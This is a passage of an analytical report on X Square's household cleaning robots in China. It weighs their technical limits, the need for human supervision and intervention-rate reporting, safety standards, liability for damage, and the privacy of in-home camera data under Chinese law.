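| Cooking or tidying in many steps | Model | People can do this by teleoperation in simulation, while models lose track or fail at one step |
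| Folding towels and trousers | Mostly the model | Centimetre precision is enough, and existing arms can fold a T-shirt |
| Plugging in a charger, fastening buttons | Touch and fine control | The decisive contact is small and often hidden from the camera |
| Washing greasy dishes, scrubbing | Possibly the hands | They must survive water and grease and press hard for a long time |
| Cleaning in narrow spaces | Body | A better model can't make a bulky robot smaller |

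X Square's own test results fit this division fairly well. Without fine-tuning, WALL-OSS-0.5 was far better at sorting blocks than at plugging in a charger. Training WALL-WM on events helped a great deal on a cluttered table but hardly at all on tasks that need precise contact. These results don't show whether Wall-B has the same weakness, but they suggest that better planning won't help much with some chores.

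One of X Square's cleaning robots spent six minutes on four books, which looks like a problem with the model. Books are rigid and easy to grip, and Hu reported that the robot seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened. It is harder to tell whether the model or the claws made folding the trousers slow, because a person controlling the same claws might have taken half the time or been just as slow. X Square could easily find out by having an operator repeat the chore with the same robot.

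### How far off a breakthrough is

Other robot makers mostly agree with Wang Qian that intelligence is the main problem. Brett Adcock, the head of Figure, has said the primary challenge is general-purpose intelligence, not manufacturing. Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of Unitree, said at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that robots still needed retraining for every new task and that their inability to adapt was holding the industry back (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from "ChatGPT moment"*).

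Wang Xingxing expected the breakthrough to take two to three years at the fastest, and five or even ten at the slowest. A year earlier, at the same conference, he had said five years at most. His company, Unitree, sells robot bodies, so he has an interest in blaming software. But he gave the longer forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading, when an optimistic forecast would have suited him better.

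His definition of a breakthrough is useful because it can be tested. A robot would have to enter an unfamiliar home or other setting and handle about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. The BEHAVIOR winner completed 48.2%, and competitors had 200 demonstrations of every task to train on. Figure's 56% came from a test in unfamiliar homes, which is closer to his definition, but that test covered only three chores.

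Software could close much of that gap within his shorter forecast if it keeps improving as fast as it did in BEHAVIOR this year. Chores that depend on touch may take longer. Wang Xingxing said that robots' movements can still go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". A company that needs a better hand has to design it, build it and test how many months of washing-up it lasts.

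## Supervision, safety and privacy in the home

Until its AI model and hands improve, a home robot needs people who can step in when something goes wrong. Some are in the room, while others watch through the robot's cameras from an office. Their supervision makes the robot safer but also lets strangers see inside the home.

### An engineer, a remote operator or a pilot

Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots currently need supervision by people who can stop them in an emergency. For its cleaning visits, X Square sends an engineer who can press an emergency stop, free a trapped wheel or pick up whatever the robot drops.

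X Square also acknowledges that a person takes over remotely when the robot is stuck. Wang Qian told Zhao and other reporters that this was a safety backstop. But the robot has to signal for help, so remote intervention only works if the robot detects that it has a problem. A robot wedged in a passage probably will, but one carrying slippers to the kitchen by mistake may not.

In full teleoperation, a person controls the robot's every movement, as 1X's employees did when Neo had a complicated chore. X Square uses teleoperation to record training data, but it hasn't said that it does so in customers' homes. Wang presents his robots as an alternative to remote-controlled machines.

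Remote intervention and teleoperation differ only in degree. A robot that an operator controls for ten seconds an hour works almost alone, but calling it autonomous is misleading if the operator is in control for 50 minutes. Evaluating a claim of autonomy therefore requires the intervention rate, meaning how often people step in per hour or per chore, and for how long. A success rate is not enough, because a robot might finish every chore but need human help each time.

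The intervention rate also determines how many operators a company needs. If each intervention takes two minutes, a robot that needs help three times an hour takes up six minutes of an operator's time, so one operator could look after at most ten robots. If each robot needs help 15 times an hour, the limit is two. The real limits would be lower, since two robots may get stuck at the same moment.

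No company seems to have published an intervention rate for its robots in homes. Wang gave no figure in April, and Figure AI's 56% is a success rate. X Square could probably calculate an intervention rate easily. Wang Hao said that when a robot can't do something, people help it and the data goes straight back to the model, so the company should have a recording of each intervention. For years, California made companies testing self-driving cars report how often a safety driver had to take over. A similar count for home robots would have to include help from the engineer and the cleaner, who can fix a mistake before any remote operator notices it.

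### A tall machine near children and pets

A robot as tall and long-armed as the one that visited Yicai could roll over a cat's tail, trap a child's finger in a drawer or drop a glass. Gong notes that children, elderly people and pets can enter its path at any moment. Even serving a glass of water is risky, according to *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. The robot has to recognize the glass, grip it, avoid obstacles, control its force and hand it over, and a mistake at any stage could hurt someone.

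An emergency stop offers limited protection because someone has to react before it works. If a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second and the engineer takes a second to notice a toddler and press the button, the hand travels half a metre first. A remote operator would react even later because of the network delay. The button is useful when a robot keeps pushing against a door, but the robot needs its own protection against sudden contact.

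*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasizes multiple sensors to avoid collisions, parts that yield on contact, and controls that cope with hardware faults and falls. Far fewer of the studies dealt with cybersecurity or standards.

X Square's choice of wheels helps with safety. Merritt reported that Neo, which walks on two legs, sometimes falls over. A walking robot that loses power may collapse onto someone nearby, while a wheeled one can usually just stop. But stopping can also cause harm, because an arm without brakes may sag and a gripper that locks shut may keep hold of a finger. The Quanta X1 Pro raises its upper body to stretch out trousers, which probably makes it easier to tip over.

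Engineers can add a separate safety controller that limits a robot's speed and force, whatever the AI model's output. X Square's launch release doesn't mention one. Such a controller would make a robot much safer, but the model would still have to avoid errors of judgement that stay within those limits, such as gently placing a kitchen knife on a low shelf.

A network failure could remove several protections at once. Hu had seen that a poor connection could make the robot's movements shaky. In a complete outage, the remote operator can't see the home or control the robot. If the model runs on a remote computer, the robot also receives no new movements after its current action chunk. It should then stand still and keep hold of anything fragile. On a cleaning visit, the engineer can handle any remaining problems, but a family hosting a robot for a month may have nobody to help. X Square doesn't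 seem to have explained what its robots do when the connection fails.

### Whether safety standards exist

AFP also reported Yang as saying that there are no recognized industry-wide safety standards yet. Taken literally, this is wrong, because ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014 and covers mobile robots that fetch and handle objects. China adopted it as a voluntary national standard, GB/T 36530, in 2018.

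The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial robots. It sets out conditions for physical contact with people and covers functional safety, or whether a robot's safety systems work when needed, in more detail than the earlier edition. National standards bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, and the final draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already calls it EN ISO 13482:2026 in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so ISO may have published it since.

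| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Safety of personal care robots | Current until the revision replaces it |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Safety of service robots | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Safety rules common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Safety of service robots in North America | In use |
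| EN IEC 62849:2026 | Performance of household robots | Published in January 2026 |
| China's humanoid and embodied AI standard system | Framework for the whole industry | Released in February 2026 |

The newest finished standard for household robots covers performance, not safety, so a robot could do well on its tests and still be dangerous. According to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026), the standard gives manufacturers common tests for indoor robots other than floor cleaners.

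China's standards framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI has six parts, including one on safety and ethics, according to Chen Zishuai (陈子帅, 2026) in the *Global Times* report *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线*. Because it includes embodied AI, wheeled robots such as X Square's should fall within it. China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) calls it a "top-level framework", meaning that it organizes the standards the industry needs. Manufacturers can't test a robot's arm against it until the detailed standards exist.

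Detailed work on standards seems to be starting outside the home. In July, the industry ministry asked for comments on proposed standards, including some for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A month earlier, China's standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), had listed 29 mandatory standards to draft or revise. These included standards for AI agents, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs, but none for home robots or humanoids. The list was only one batch, but China doesn't appear to have a mandatory safety standard written specifically for robots like X Square's. General product-safety law still applies to them.

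Safety standards are further along for industrial robots than for home robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that in September an American industry body completed its safety series for industrial mobile robots with a standard on the user's responsibilities. Unlike a factory, which can train its staff and keep visitors out, a family can't train a toddler to stay away from a moving arm.

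Yang is therefore right in practice, if not literally. The 2014 standard predates home robots controlled by large neural networks, and no newer standard seems to have become the accepted test for them. Sárosi also found that researchers' use of key safety standards lags behind the technology. Certification under ISO 13482 would still be useful because it would show that somebody had checked the robot's basic protections. X Square doesn't seem to have announced any such certification for its Quanta robots.

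### Who pays for a broken vase

If a robot breaks a vase during a cleaning visit, the customer could complain to 58.com, which sold the visit, or to X Square, which made the robot and sent the engineer. China's Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, and employers liable for harm their staff wrongfully cause at work. X Square could be liable whether its model or a remote employee moved the arm. But the customer would have to show a defect if the model moved it, and probably carelessness if an employee did, without knowing which it was.

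Li Zhi and Chen Yingying (李智, 陈盈盈, 2025), two legal scholars at Shanghai University, argue in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* that robots which combine a machine with data can make responsibility hard to enforce. They want the law to give everyone involved clear duties. The *People's Daily* commentary also calls for settling liability in advance, including for cases where a robot fails to report an elderly person's fall, and suggests that policymakers consider insurance for rented robots.

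In June, Beijing launched a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). That could help investigators establish which robot damaged something in a home and how well its owner had maintained it. To determine whether the AI model or a remote operator was controlling the robot at the time, they would need a log of its commands, its camera images and every remote takeover.

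Such a log would also be a detailed record of family life. In *Your robotic vacuum is a witness*, Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) point out that home devices now generate evidence continuously. They begin with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. Recordings that a company keeps in case of accidents could be used as evidence in a divorce case.

### What the cameras see

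X Square's cleaning robot can hardly avoid filming letters, medicine, dirty laundry and anyone who walks past. Windl, Leusmann and colleagues note in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* that future home robots will be able to enter every room and move things around. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot that puts clothes away has to open the wardrobe and look inside.

According to Hu, the 58.com booking page says that the service will collect data and that user data is protected. Liang adds that the robot starts only after the customer agrees, and that the companies mask the raw data to hide identities and don't share it with third parties. Li describes the application form for longer stays without mentioning filming, visitors or children, though X Square may cover these in a later contract.

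Masking is hardest during remote intervention, because an operator guiding a gripper around a child needs a clear, live view of the child. A lower intervention rate would therefore also be good for privacy. X Square hasn't said publicly who its operators are, whether they see faces or whether the company keeps what they see. Speaking of home robots in general, Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology told AFP, "We don't know where that data is going."

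Robot vacuum cleaners show how home robots can compromise privacy. Kaspersky's *Rise of the robot vacuum cleaners* describes leaked images from development versions of iRobot's machines, including one of a person on the toilet. Contract workers who labelled such images for AI training had posted them online. iRobot said that the people in the trial had agreed to the recording, but they had surely not agreed to have the images shared online. Corbett (2026) warns in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* that hackers may also be able to access the data that robot vacuums gather.

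### What Chinese law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company to explain why it is collecting personal information and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose. The company usually needs voluntary, informed consent, but it can rely on other grounds, such as needing the information to fulfil a contract. Sensitive information, such as health details, generally requires separate consent. All personal information about children under 14 counts as sensitive, and a parent or guardian must agree to its use. The Civil Code also forbids filming inside someone's home without their explicit consent, unless another law allows it.

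A customer's agreement therefore doesn't cover other people in the room. An adult visitor would normally have to agree separately, and a visiting child's parents would have to agree on the child's behalf. The law exempts people who handle information for their own family affairs, but that exemption wouldn't apply to a company training a model.

Alibaba's 2024 privacy policy for its 精灵未来家 smart-home app has users promise that their family members and anyone else using the system know about the policy and accept it. This promise doesn't mean that anyone has asked visitors whether they accept it. It isn't known whether X Square uses a similar clause.

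The law may still apply to recordings with masked faces. It exempts anonymized information, which nobody can trace back to a person, but not de-identified information, which someone could trace by combining it with other facts. A video with blurred faces may still show a name on a parcel or a distinctive living room, so it probably counts as de-identified.

### The case for collecting the data

The companies have a good defence of their data collection. They tell customers about it, and the supervisor on Yicai's visit said openly that X Square used the data to improve its algorithms. A customer who refuses should still get a clean home, since the human cleaner can do the work with the robot switched off. Robots also have to learn about homes, and Christoforos Mavrogiannis told AFP that researchers learn far more by watching a robot work in the world than by keeping it in a laboratory.

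Critics can accept all this and still object to how much data the companies keep. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher, told Gong that robots should process images and make decisions locally as far as possible, and should collect only what the task requires. A robot needs an image of a table for only a few minutes to tidy it, but X Square wants to keep the image to train a general model, and images of messier tables are more useful for training. A customer might be happy with the first use but not the second, yet in Liang's account customers can only choose whether to turn the robot on.

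Some companies plan to start with less private places. Huang Qingqiu, the technology chief of the Chinese robotics company Moqi, said in November that it was more realistic to develop robots' abilities in hotels and apartments before moving into family homes. X Square would probably answer that its robots need to learn about things a hotel room doesn't have, such as school bags, a litter box or a half-finished breakfast.

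Consent is easier to defend for a three-hour visit, all of which the customer can watch, than for a month-long stay. Over a month, guests come and go, people forget about the cameras, and a family may change its mind. X Square can delete a recording when a family asks, but removing the recording's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. The company could let families review recordings before they leave the home, ask separately for permission to train on them, and have the robot show a light whenever a remote operator is watching.
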